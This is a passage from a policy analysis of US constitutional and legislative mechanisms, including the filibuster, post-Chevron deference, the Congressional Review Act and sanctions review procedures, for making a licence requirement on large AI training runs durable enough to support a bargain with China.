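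Democrats now have 56 senators and need 51 votes to change the precedent, because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them. They can therefore lose five members, and at least four have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Chuck Schumer, whom they re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not committed himself. Abolition would gain them little yet, since Trump can veto their bills until January 2029.

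The licence statute would be most at risk if one party then held the White House and both chambers, opposed the limit, and had 51 senators willing to end the filibuster. In the earlier example, the 40 opponents would need to gain only 11 seats, or ten with the vice president's vote. China would have to judge both how much those senators value the filibuster and how much they dislike the limit.

A smaller reform could matter sooner. Senators Merkley and Daines, a Democrat and a Republican, have proposed keeping the 60-vote threshold in general but letting bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority. Their plan needs 67 votes to be adopted. Opposition to an AI restraint could easily come from both parties, so a bill to repeal it might qualify for the simple-majority vote.

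### How long laws last in practice

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long major laws lasted before a later Congress amended them. They argued that a law's durability depends partly on conditions when it passed, especially whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. Laws passed under divided government were more likely to be amended, perhaps because they contain compromises that neither side likes. A foreign government should therefore be careful about treating a bipartisan vote as proof that a restraint will stay as written, although an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

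*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress ended or changed them quite often. Programmes were more at risk the further later elections moved the party balance in Congress from that of the Congress that created them. Most of these programmes spend money, and Congress can end or shrink them through its regular budget decisions. A prohibition like the licence requirement stays in force if Congress does nothing, so it should be harder to remove, but the regulator that enforces it would still need funding.

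Some laws last because people come to depend on them, which Levinson and Sachs (2015) treated as a kind of functional entrenchment. Congress could repeal Social Security, the federal pension system, but tens of millions of voters receive its payments. The licence statute would have no such group behind it. Its benefit, preventing a disaster, would be spread over the whole population, while its costs would fall on a few rich companies with good lobbyists. Licence holders might come to value a rule that kept new competitors out, but they would also want a higher threshold for themselves.

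Physical obstacles would not help much either. Congress could discourage companies from building data centres, but companies also need them to run existing models for customers. They could switch much of that capacity to training soon after a repeal.

The 60-vote threshold also makes the licence statute harder to pass in the first place. If the Senate abolished the filibuster, supporters could pass the statute with 51 votes, but their opponents could repeal it after gaining two seats, or one if the vice president broke the tie for them.

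Supporters would need 60 votes again whenever they wanted to update the statute. Merrill (2018) observed in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that political polarisation has made basic regulatory laws, such as the antitrust statute of 1890, extremely hard to amend. When Congress cannot revise such a law, the agencies and judges who interpret it largely decide how it applies to new technology. Opponents without the votes to repeal the licence statute would therefore have good reason to try to change those interpretations.

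## Writing limits that agencies and courts will keep

The licence statute applies to training runs above a threshold, so its effect depends on the threshold and on what counts as a training run. Congress can write both into the statute, where only another Act can change them, or leave them to the regulator. A regulator can keep the limit up to date, but a new president's appointees could use the same discretion to weaken it.

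### How agencies could change what a law meant

In 1981 the Reagan administration relaxed a Clean Air Act permit requirement without asking Congress. The Act required companies to get a permit before building or altering a major "stationary source" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recently counted individual pieces of equipment as sources, but it now let states count a whole factory as one source. A company could then install a polluting furnace without a permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise.

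The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and gave judges a two-step test for such cases. They first had to decide whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had not, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the law differently. In *Brand X* (2005), a case about cable internet, the Court confirmed that an agency could change its reading. It could even reject a reading that a court had already adopted, unless that court had found the law unambiguous.

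These rulings would have been very useful to a regulator hostile to the licence statute. Developers build a model in stages, usually a long initial run and then further training to improve particular skills. If the statute had said only "training run", judges might well have let one administration add the stages together and the next count each one separately, which would have brought some models below the threshold.

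The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with six justices in the majority. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves, and that every statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. The Court did not reopen cases already decided under *Chevron*, so the EPA's factory rule remains lawful.

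Agencies still have some influence. Judges defer to their findings of fact and their policy choices, and give extra weight to a reading that an agency adopted soon after the law passed and has kept ever since. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term. The Supreme Court cited a law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. Words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" also give an agency discretion, though judges decide its limits.

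### Net neutrality under three presidents

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose them only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act. If broadband is an "information service", the FCC has little power over it. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) traces how the FCC switched back and forth between the two classifications.

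| FCC decision | Classification of broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, under Obama | Telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | Upheld it under *Chevron* |
| 2017, under Trump | Information service, rules repealed | Upheld it under *Chevron* |
| April 2024, under Biden | Telecommunications service, rules restored | Suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down in January 2025 |

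The FCC's membership changed in those years, but Congress did not change the relevant definitions. The 2024 vote was 3–2 along party lines (Hamilton 2024). Commissioners serve fixed terms and no party may hold more than three seats, but a new president could usually gain a majority within months by filling vacancies, without dismissing anyone. Putting a similar commission in charge of the licence statute would not have protected the statute from elections as long as the commission could reinterpret it.

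The 2024 order reached the courts just after *Loper Bright*. In the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three appeals judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The Act defines an information service as one that offers "a capability" for retrieving information, among other things. The judges reasoned that broadband providers plainly offer customers that capability, even though companies such as Netflix supply the content. They also noted that the FCC had treated internet access as an information service for most of the two decades after Congress wrote the definition in 1996.

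The ruling makes policy more stable, but supporters of net neutrality oppose the policy it locks in. A future FCC that wants the rules back will probably need a new Act of Congress, which opponents can filibuster. A court's reading of the licence statute could be just as hard to change. If a court held that all stages of training count together, the next regulator could not easily separate them, and if it held that they count separately, supporters of the limit would need 60 senators to correct it. Drafters should therefore settle foreseeable disputes in the text, and the first regulator should issue its interpretations soon after the statute passes, while courts may still give them extra weight.

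But one appeals court cannot settle a question for the whole country. Several public-interest groups chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court, and one of their lawyers said in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet* (2025) that the ruling conflicts with decisions in two other circuits. Another order could come before different judges, because when companies sue in several appeals courts, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random to hear the case.

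*Loper Bright* also makes it harder to limit AI under existing law. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs, but not to forbid them. An administration that wanted to forbid them under the Act would have to persuade a judge that the best reading of the Act, not just a reasonable one, allows it to do so.

### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance, so an agency with a good argument from the text may still lose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA push the country's electricity generation away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel about $430 billion of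 student debt.

The doctrine has since divided the justices. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but the majority disagreed on why.

| Justices | Result | View of the major questions doctrine |
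|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Against the tariffs | It applies, even to emergencies and foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Against the tariffs | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading of the Act gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | For the tariffs | It should not apply in foreign affairs, as The Washington Times (2026) reported of Kavanaugh's dissent |

The major questions doctrine can restrain presidents of either party. Conservatives used it against Biden's environmental policies before it helped defeat Trump's tariffs (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*).

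If a president limited training runs under an old emergency law as part of a bargain with China, the government would argue that the doctrine does not cover foreign affairs. Three justices have accepted that argument and three have rejected it, so neither Beijing nor American developers could rely on the outcome. The 1977 Act would be a poor basis anyway, because it covers only property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, which would exclude many American training runs. A new statute can avoid the problem by stating plainly that the regulator may stop a training run by refusing a licence, whatever the cost to the developer.

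Courts have also stopped an agency from using a minor power to abolish a major requirement. Long-distance telephone companies once had to file their prices with the FCC, which could "modify" the requirement. The FCC used that power to make filing optional for every company except the dominant one, AT&T. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "modify" means to make moderate changes. A regulator with a power to "adjust" the licence threshold would face the same objection if it set the threshold so high that nobody needed a licence. Writing a maximum into the statute would be safer still.

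### How much Congress can leave to the regulator

Congress cannot give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges have enforced this requirement very loosely. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground, both in 1935. In 2019, four justices signalled interest in a stricter rule.

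The Supreme Court declined, by six votes to three, to require a numerical limit in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. An advocacy group argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress therefore had to cap them with a number or a fixed rate. The Communications Act tells the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as barring it from collecting either less or more than the subsidies require.

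The justices also accepted that the subsidised services could change with technology, because each one still had to be essential, affordable and already in wide use. Congress could likewise fix the kind of AI model it wants to cover and let the regulator work out how much compute currently produces one. The justices pointed out that a standard in words can be strict, and that a numerical cap can leave an agency with almost unlimited power if it is high enough.

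A private company calculates what the fund needs, and the Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC can revise the figures and makes the final decision. An AI regulator could similarly ask outside auditors to test models, as long as the regulator itself decided how to act on the results.

### How a new Congress can cancel a rule

A threshold set by agency rule has less protection in the Senate than one set by statute. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new rule by joint resolution within 60 legislative days of receiving it, and opponents cannot filibuster the resolution. The president can veto it, so presidents rarely lose their own agencies' rules this way. The danger comes after an election, because the next Congress gets a fresh period to cancel any rule that an agency submitted with fewer than 60 legislative days left in the session.

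Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, counts one cancellation under the Act before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. In some of the 2025 cases, Congress went beyond the Act's usual limits. It cancelled three federal waivers that allowed California to set stricter vehicle emissions standards, although the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had concluded that the waivers were not rules. It also cancelled several public land management plans that earlier administrations had never submitted to Congress because nobody had thought they were rules.

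Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, warned in *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review) that Congress could now cancel actions dating back to 1996. He also argued that careful timing had protected the Biden administration's most important rules, which were finished before the next Congress's review period began on 16 August 2024. Revesz was judging his own office's work, but the list of 22 cancelled rules supports him on this point, since it includes none of them. A new administration could still repeal those rules, but only through a new rulemaking.

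After a cancellation, the agency also may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorises it, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. Agencies had still reissued two cancelled rules in changed form by 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* reports.

No court ruled on what "substantially the same" means until August 2025, when the Sixth Circuit considered an FCC order on data breaches. In 2017, Congress had cancelled a much broader privacy order that included similar requirements. Hart-Curran explains that the majority compared the two orders as wholes and found that they were not substantially the same, while the dissenting judge thought this approach let agencies evade Congress through minor changes. The FCC later had the case put on hold while it reviewed the order,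 so the ruling may not survive.

Under the majority's approach, if Congress struck down an AI regulator's rule, the regulator would have more trouble replacing a short rule containing only a threshold than a long one covering many subjects, because any new threshold rule would closely resemble the short one. The licence statute could avoid this by exempting threshold rules from the Act, which already exempts the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy. But the California case shows that a determined majority in Congress might ignore the exemption, and the Act bars courts from reviewing most of what Congress does under it.

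### Three versions of the licence clause

The threshold in the licence statute could take any of these forms. The figure of 10^26 operations, which comes from Biden's 2023 order, is only an illustration.

1. **Fixed number:** "No person may carry out training that takes more than 10^26 operations without a licence."
2. **Adjustable number:** "No person may carry out training that takes more than 10^26 operations, or a lower number that the regulator sets by rule, without a licence. The regulator must lower the number as far as necessary, and no further, to cover models as capable as the best that 10^26 operations could produce when this Act became law."
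3. **General standard:** "No person may carry out training that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety without a licence. The regulator must define such training by rule."

The first two also need a definition of training. It should cover all the computation that creates or improves a model, including work in separate stages or at separate sites. It should also specify whether the computation that produces training data counts, since developers increasingly use one model to write that data for another.

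**Court challenge.** The fixed number is the safest, because Congress has made the decision itself. A developer could dispute only whether its own project counts. The adjustable number should also survive, because it gives the regulator an explicit task with a limit in both directions, much like the "sufficient" payments to the telephone fund. Disputes about whether two models are equally capable would be largely factual, so judges would tend to defer to the regulator if it explained its tests. The general standard would probably pass the loose test for delegation, but it is vulnerable to a major questions challenge. A developer facing the loss of a multibillion-dollar project would argue that Congress never clearly allowed the regulator to halt most advanced AI development.

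**Reversal.** Only Congress can change the fixed number. Under the adjustable version, a hostile regulator could withdraw earlier reductions, or a new Congress could cancel a recent one, but neither step would raise the threshold above 10^26. The general standard sets no such ceiling. New appointees could define unreasonable risk so narrowly that no planned project met the definition. They would have to justify the change, but they could cite new evidence or give more weight to the limit's economic cost. If Congress instead cancelled the regulator's definition under the Congressional Review Act, the statute would remain law but might no longer require anyone to get a licence.

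The fixed number does worst on obsolescence. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about 3 × 10^24, or 3 percent of the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more ordinary projects above 10^26, giving their owners a reason to lobby for repeal. With the adjustable number, a willing regulator could lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models, but judges who would defer to its reasons for lowering the threshold might also defer to its reasons for leaving it alone. Neither number helps much if developers make models more capable without more training, for example by letting them compute for longer when they answer. The general standard could cover some of those advances if it applied to more than training.

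The adjustable number is the best of the three for a bargain with China because Chinese officials could see in advance the weakest threshold a later president's appointees could lawfully set. They would also know that this threshold would restrict less each year, so Congress might add automatic scheduled reductions.

All three versions specify only who must apply for a licence, so a lax regulator could still grant one to every applicant. The statute should list what a developer must prove about a model's safety and require the regulator to refuse a licence to any developer who does not.

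## Making the president ask Congress before easing a restraint

Even a tightly worded licence statute might let the president relax it in some cases, for example if China broke the bargain. Congress might want to grant that power but keep the ability to cancel any use of it by a vote alone. The Constitution does not allow this, and the substitute Congress has used is much weaker than it looks.

### Why Congress cannot cancel a decision by its own vote

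For about 50 years, Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into statutes. These provisions gave the executive branch a power but let one or both chambers cancel the resulting decisions without the president's signature.

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court ruled for him, seven to two, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The majority held that a vote that changes someone's legal rights is an act of lawmaking, so it has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Justice White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained similar provisions.

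The justices struck down the House's veto but left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place, so the executive branch kept the power without the check Congress had attached to it. The same could happen to the licence statute if it let one chamber cancel a presidential exemption. To prevent this, the drafter could add a clause ending the power to grant exemptions if a court strikes down the check on it.

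The Court accepted that Congress may still demand reports and impose waiting periods. Congress therefore replaced many legislative vetoes with joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Under the original 1976 law on national emergencies, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency on their own. In 2019, after the change, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of overriding him.

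Congress can use joint resolutions in two ways. Under a review-and-disapproval provision, the president must report a planned action and then wait, giving Congress time to pass a joint resolution against it. Under an approval requirement, the president may not act until Congress passes a law permitting the action. The important difference is that if Congress does nothing, the president may act under the first but not the second.

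### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

The best-known recent review-and-disapproval provision is section 216 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA). According to Sanction Law's *Congress Seeks Review Process for Sanctions Easing. Precedent for the Future?*, senators pushed for it after news reports that the new Trump administration had considered ending the Russia sanctions on its own. The final law passed the House by 419 votes to 3 and the Senate by 98 to 2, well above the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

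Section 216, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, covers three kinds of action: ending a listed sanction, waiving it for a particular person, and issuing a licence that "significantly alters" American foreign policy towards Russia. A licence here means permission to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The procedure works like this:

1. The president sends Congress a report that describes the action, gives the reasons for it, and states whether it is meant to change policy towards Russia significantly.
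2. The president must then wait 30 calendar days, or 60 if the report arrives between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break. The president may act sooner only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval.
3. During that time, the majority or minority leader of either chamber may introduce a resolution of approval or disapproval. If a committee has not dealt with it after ten days, it leaves the committee automatically.
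4. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait another 12 days, which is roughly the time the Constitution allows for signing or vetoing it.
5. If the president vetoes the resolution, there is a further wait of ten days, so that Congress can try to override the veto.
6. If the resolution becomes law, the president may not take the action. Otherwise, the president may go ahead once the waiting periods are over.

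Section 216 bars Senate debate on the motion to take up a resolution, so opponents cannot filibuster that motion. But it does not limit debate on the resolution itself, so supporters still need 60 votes to end debate. The arms sales law and the Congressional Review Act avoid this problem by limiting debate to ten hours.

Trump signed CAATSA on 2 August 2017 but called it "significantly flawed". In his signing statement, he objected that parts of section 216 conflict with *Chadha*, but said he still expected to honour the waiting periods. The 12-day wait begins as soon as both chambers have voted, so their vote limits what the president may do before the resolution becomes law. The objection seems reasonable, and a drafter can avoid it by setting one longer wait that runs from the date of the report, whatever Congress does.

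### The Iran deal and Rusal

Congress had already used a similar procedure for the Iran nuclear deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 made President Obama send the agreement to Congress, which he did in July, and barred him from easing statutory sanctions during the 60-day review. On 10 September, a Senate motion to end debate on a resolution of disapproval failed 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans in voting for the motion. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution to approve the deal.

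Majorities in both chambers opposed the Iran deal, but it took effect without Obama having to use his veto. A treaty would have needed 67 senators in favour, while under the review Act 34 were enough to protect the deal by sustaining a veto.

Section 216 was tested in the case of Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal and its parent, En+. Aluminium prices rose sharply. After eight months of negotiations, Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent and to give up control of its board. The Treasury then told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on Rusal, En+ and a linked power company but keep those on Deripaska.

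The Treasury sent its report on 19 December 2018, as members were leaving for the holidays. In the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Senator Schumer complained that this left even less time in an already tight timetable. The review would end on 17 January, and a resolution had to spend ten days in committee before he could force it to the floor. Any resolution introduced before the new Congress met on 3 January would have died with the old one. Schumer introduced his before he had decided whether to support it, to keep the option open. A drafter could keep a recess from using up the review period by counting only days when Congress is in session.

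On 16 January 2019, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short. The House passed a resolution of disapproval the next day by 362 votes to 53, with 136 Republicans in favour. The Treasury lifted the sanctions ten days later.

Fewer House members would probably have voted to stop the Rusal deal if the decision had been theirs. The Senate had already failed to act, so representatives could look tough on Russia without disrupting the aluminium market. The deal also had merit, because it included the agreement the Treasury wanted to reduce Deripaska's control of the companies. Still, a foreign government can have very little confidence that a limit will stay in place under a procedure that lets sanctions relief go ahead against the votes of 362 representatives and 57 senators.

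### The votes under each device

Suppose a president is determined to relax the licence statute. The table assumes that all seats are filled and every member votes.

| | Review and disapproval | Approval requirement |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The president may relax the limit | The limit stays |
| Votes needed to keep the limit | 290 representatives and 67 senators, to override a veto | 218 representatives or 41 senators |
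| Votes needed to keep it if the law restricts Senate debate | The same | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Votes that let the president go ahead | 34 senators or 146 representatives, by sustaining a veto | 218 representatives and 60 senators, or 51 senators if the law restricts debate |

In the earlier example, the licence statute passed the Senate by 60 votes to 40. If its 40 opponents kept their seats and one of their allies became president, a review-and-disapproval provision would not protect the statute, because the president could veto a disapproval resolution and would need only 34 of them to sustain the veto. Under an approval requirement with ordinary debate, the same president would need 60 votes, and so would have to win over 20 more senators. The outcome when Congress does not act therefore matters more than the length of the review or the quality of the report.

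Restricting debate helps Congress pass a resolution of disapproval, although the president can still veto it, but under an approval requirement it helps the president, who then needs 51 senators instead of 60. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out in *The Legislative Veto After Chadha* (1984) that an approval requirement with a guaranteed quick vote would restore most of what Congress had lost. Either chamber could stop the president by voting no, much as the House had stopped Chadha's reprieve, but the law would not change without the president's signature.

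If a ban contains no waiver, a president who wants to lift it already has to ask Congress for a new law. Adding an approval requirement changes little legally and mainly gives the president a faster route to that law. The licence statute would therefore be most durable with neither a waiver nor the special procedure. If the president must be able to seek relief quickly, guaranteeing a vote without limiting Senate debate would keep the 60-vote threshold.

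Either chamber can also easily suspend special procedures. According to the U.S. Code, each chamber adopted those in section 216 as part of its own rules and can change them at any time. In March 2025, House Democrats wanted to force a vote on ending the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The emergencies law gives a House committee 15 calendar days to act on such a resolution, but the Republican majority passed a rule declaring that the remaining days of the session were not calendar days for this purpose. A majority that supports the president can use this tactic to protect him under a review-and-disapproval provision, but under an approval requirement it would only delay the relief he wanted.

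### Approval requirements in practice

Requiring congressional approval need not freeze policy when support for a change is broad. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress must pass a law before the United States can begin civilian nuclear trade with a country that does not meet certain non-proliferation conditions. India had tested nuclear weapons and did not accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, so President George W. Bush needed approval for a trade agreement with it. In 2008 the House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13.

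The 2023 law against leaving NATO also requires approval. Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state, sponsored it. A president can leave only with a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an Act of Congress, and the law forbids the government to spend money on leaving without that approval. Thirty-four senators could block the two-thirds vote, but blocking both routes would take 41, because an Act of Congress needs 60 senators and a majority of the House.

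The NATO clause has no waiver, so a president would have to defy it openly, relying on the Justice Department's 2020 opinion on treaties. A president could also damage the alliance without leaving it, for instance by withdrawing troops or announcing that the United States will not defend a particular ally. Congress partly addressed this in the defence bill of December 2025, which restricts keeping fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days. The licence statute would need similar protection, because a president who could not repeal it might still exempt the most important training runs.

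### The gap that opened after 2022

A review provision covers only what its drafters listed. Section 216 applies to sanctions under CAATSA, two earlier Ukraine laws, and a set of Obama-era executive orders. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration imposed sanctions mostly under its April 2021 executive order, which Section 216 does not list.

Whether section 216 covers a sanction depends on the sanction's legal basis, not its date. The Office of Senator Gallego's *No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act*, a summary of a bill to close this gap, is therefore not quite right to describe the section as covering only sanctions that were in place when CAATSA passed. The Treasury sanctioned Rusal eight months after CAATSA became law, and section 216 still applied because the Treasury had used two of the listed orders. FDD's *On Crimea and Russia Sanctions Relief, Congress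 Has Leverage* (2025) explains that the Biden administration took advantage of this before leaving office. It placed hundreds of Russian targets, including the biggest banks, under one of the listed orders, in some cases for a second time. Trump would have to report to Congress before lifting those measures.

The gap still left the Treasury considerable freedom. In April 2025 it removed Karina Rotenberg, the wife of a Russian billionaire, from the sanctions list. In October the administration sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, but it did so under the 2021 order. The Treasury later issued licences for dealings with Rosneft's German subsidiary and with Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia. In March 2026, after war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, it temporarily allowed buyers to take Russian oil already at sea.

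Congress could argue that section 216 covers some of these licences anyway, because its clause on licences applies to any licensing action that significantly alters foreign policy towards Russia. Unlike the clauses on ending and waiving sanctions, that clause does not refer to the list of covered laws and orders. But the administration makes the first judgment about what is significant. In the Rusal case, the Treasury concluded that ending sanctions on one of the world's largest metal companies was not intended to alter foreign policy significantly. Because it was ending sanctions, it had to report to Congress regardless, and its conclusion affected only which committees handled the matter. If the administration reaches the same conclusion about a licence, Congress gets no report.

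The NOPE Act would add sanctions under the 2021 order to section 216 and treat every licence affecting Russian energy as significant. The energy provision would expire once the secretary of state certified that Russia had ended the war and credibly committed to a just peace, including compensation for Ukraine. Keating (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed much the same in the House in June, but let the president skip the wait for some energy licences. One exception covers emergency repairs to tankers, and another covers any "urgent need to mitigate an economic impact" in a country other than Russia. A president could probably invoke the second exception whenever oil prices rose.

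Both proposals would keep section 216's default outcome, so they would give Congress more to review without making it easier to stop a president. Congress has since passed another sanctions law, the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which may have changed how much of the gap remains. Trump signed it on 18 September (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law*, 2026).

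The licence statute could have a similar gap if its review clause listed particular waivers or orders, because a later administration could grant the same relief under a different power. The clause would be safer if it described the result, for example any decision that lets a developer do a training run above the threshold without meeting the safety conditions. A test based on compute would also leave less room for argument than the word "significantly".

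### Review of chip exports

Congress is now close to applying this device to AI hardware. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes how quickly US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have changed. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the ban within months, and decided in December to allow sales of the far more powerful H200. It did not ask Congress before making any of these changes.

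The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review some sales of AI chips to China and other listed countries. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful chips to these countries.

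Mast took the review procedure from the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law, none of which blocked a sale. But Khawam argues that the more useful oversight happens earlier and informally. The State Department usually shows planned sales to the relevant committees before it gives formal notice, and it generally does not proceed while a senior member has a "hold" on one. This gives Congress some influence as long as the administration cooperates. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel, and Congress's only remedy was another joint resolution.

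The review in Mast's bill is in some ways weaker than section 216. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) requires Congress to enact its resolution within 30 days of receiving the notice, and the review clause provides no fast route to the floor and no extra wait after a vote or a veto. A president can hold a resolution for up to 12 calendar days before vetoing it, so both chambers would have to pass it in less than three weeks to leave time for an override. In summer the department would have to give 60 days' notice, but Congress would still have only 30 days to enact the resolution. Congress could pass a law against the sale later, but the chips might already be in China.

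Other parts of the text are stronger. It forbids general licences, so the department could not approve a whole class of sales with one document. Each notice would have to state the buyer's name and the number of chips, and certify that the buyer does not help China's military or intelligence services. This would at least make each sale public enough to debate.

The flat ban on the most powerful chips stays in place if Congress does nothing. It has no emergency waiver, so a president who wanted to sell those chips would need a new law. But two years after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, the Commerce Department may change the technical definitions of both tiers. It would have to consult Congress, find that the change does not harm national security, and win a majority on a committee of executive agencies. A president who controls those agencies could probably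 meet those conditions, and chips above the old line could then be sold without a vote in Congress.

The bill requires the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the lower tier as well until two weeks after it delivers the strategy. An administration that dislikes the law therefore gains nothing by delaying the strategy, because the delay blocks sales it wants to allow. This provision is worth copying in the licence statute, which could forbid all training runs above the threshold until the regulator has issued its safety rules.

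### Where the chip bills stand

The chip measures have been moving through Congress as part of the yearly defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had approved its version by 216 votes to 212. The same month, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) said in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* that the AI OVERWATCH Act would go into a package of changes to the Senate version, along with two related bills. One would require chip sellers to track where their products end up, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

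House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include all three measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not signalled support for them before. The measures are not yet law, and at the same stage in 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop a similar one from the final defence bill.

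The defence bill is a good place for a review provision because vetoing the bill is politically damaging for a president. Trump did veto it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. If the provision were in a bill that was easier to veto, a president who opposed it could block that bill, and supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers just to obtain a weak check.

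According to Faisal, under the agreed version the ban on chips as powerful as Nvidia's current Blackwell generation would last at least 18 months, and Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the 18 months begin when the bill becomes law, they will end in mid-2028, before the next president takes office. The ban would therefore bind mainly the current administration.

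These bills limit what Chinese companies can buy and leave American companies free to train whatever they like, so they would not reassure China in the imagined bargain. But they show that a large bipartisan group in Congress is willing to take a decision about AI away from the president, at least when the purpose is to stay ahead of China.

### A clause for the licence statute

If the drafter decides that the president must have some power to relax the licence statute, the clause could read:

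"The president may not suspend this Act, or exempt any person or training run from it, until Congress enacts a joint resolution that describes and permits the exemption. If a court holds this requirement invalid, no one may grant an exemption."

Chinese officials would then have to estimate whether 41 senators would keep opposing any easing of the restraint, which they could study from voting records and public statements. Under a review-and-disapproval provision, they would have to hope that 67 senators would oppose it.

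The most likely objection is that Congress may be too slow in an emergency, for example if American intelligence found that China was secretly carrying out a huge training run. The licence statute could let the president act first, but only briefly. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets a president impose some tariffs for up to 150 days, and only Congress can extend them. The licence statute could similarly allow one 60-day exemption, after which the limit would return unless Congress had voted to lift it. It would also have to forbid a second exemption on the same grounds, or a president could declare a new emergency every two months. Even one exemption is risky, because 60 days may be long enough to finish a large training run, and restoring the limit would not undo it. Congress could reduce that risk by capping the compute a developer may use during the exemption.

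## Designing a regulator after the end of for-cause protection

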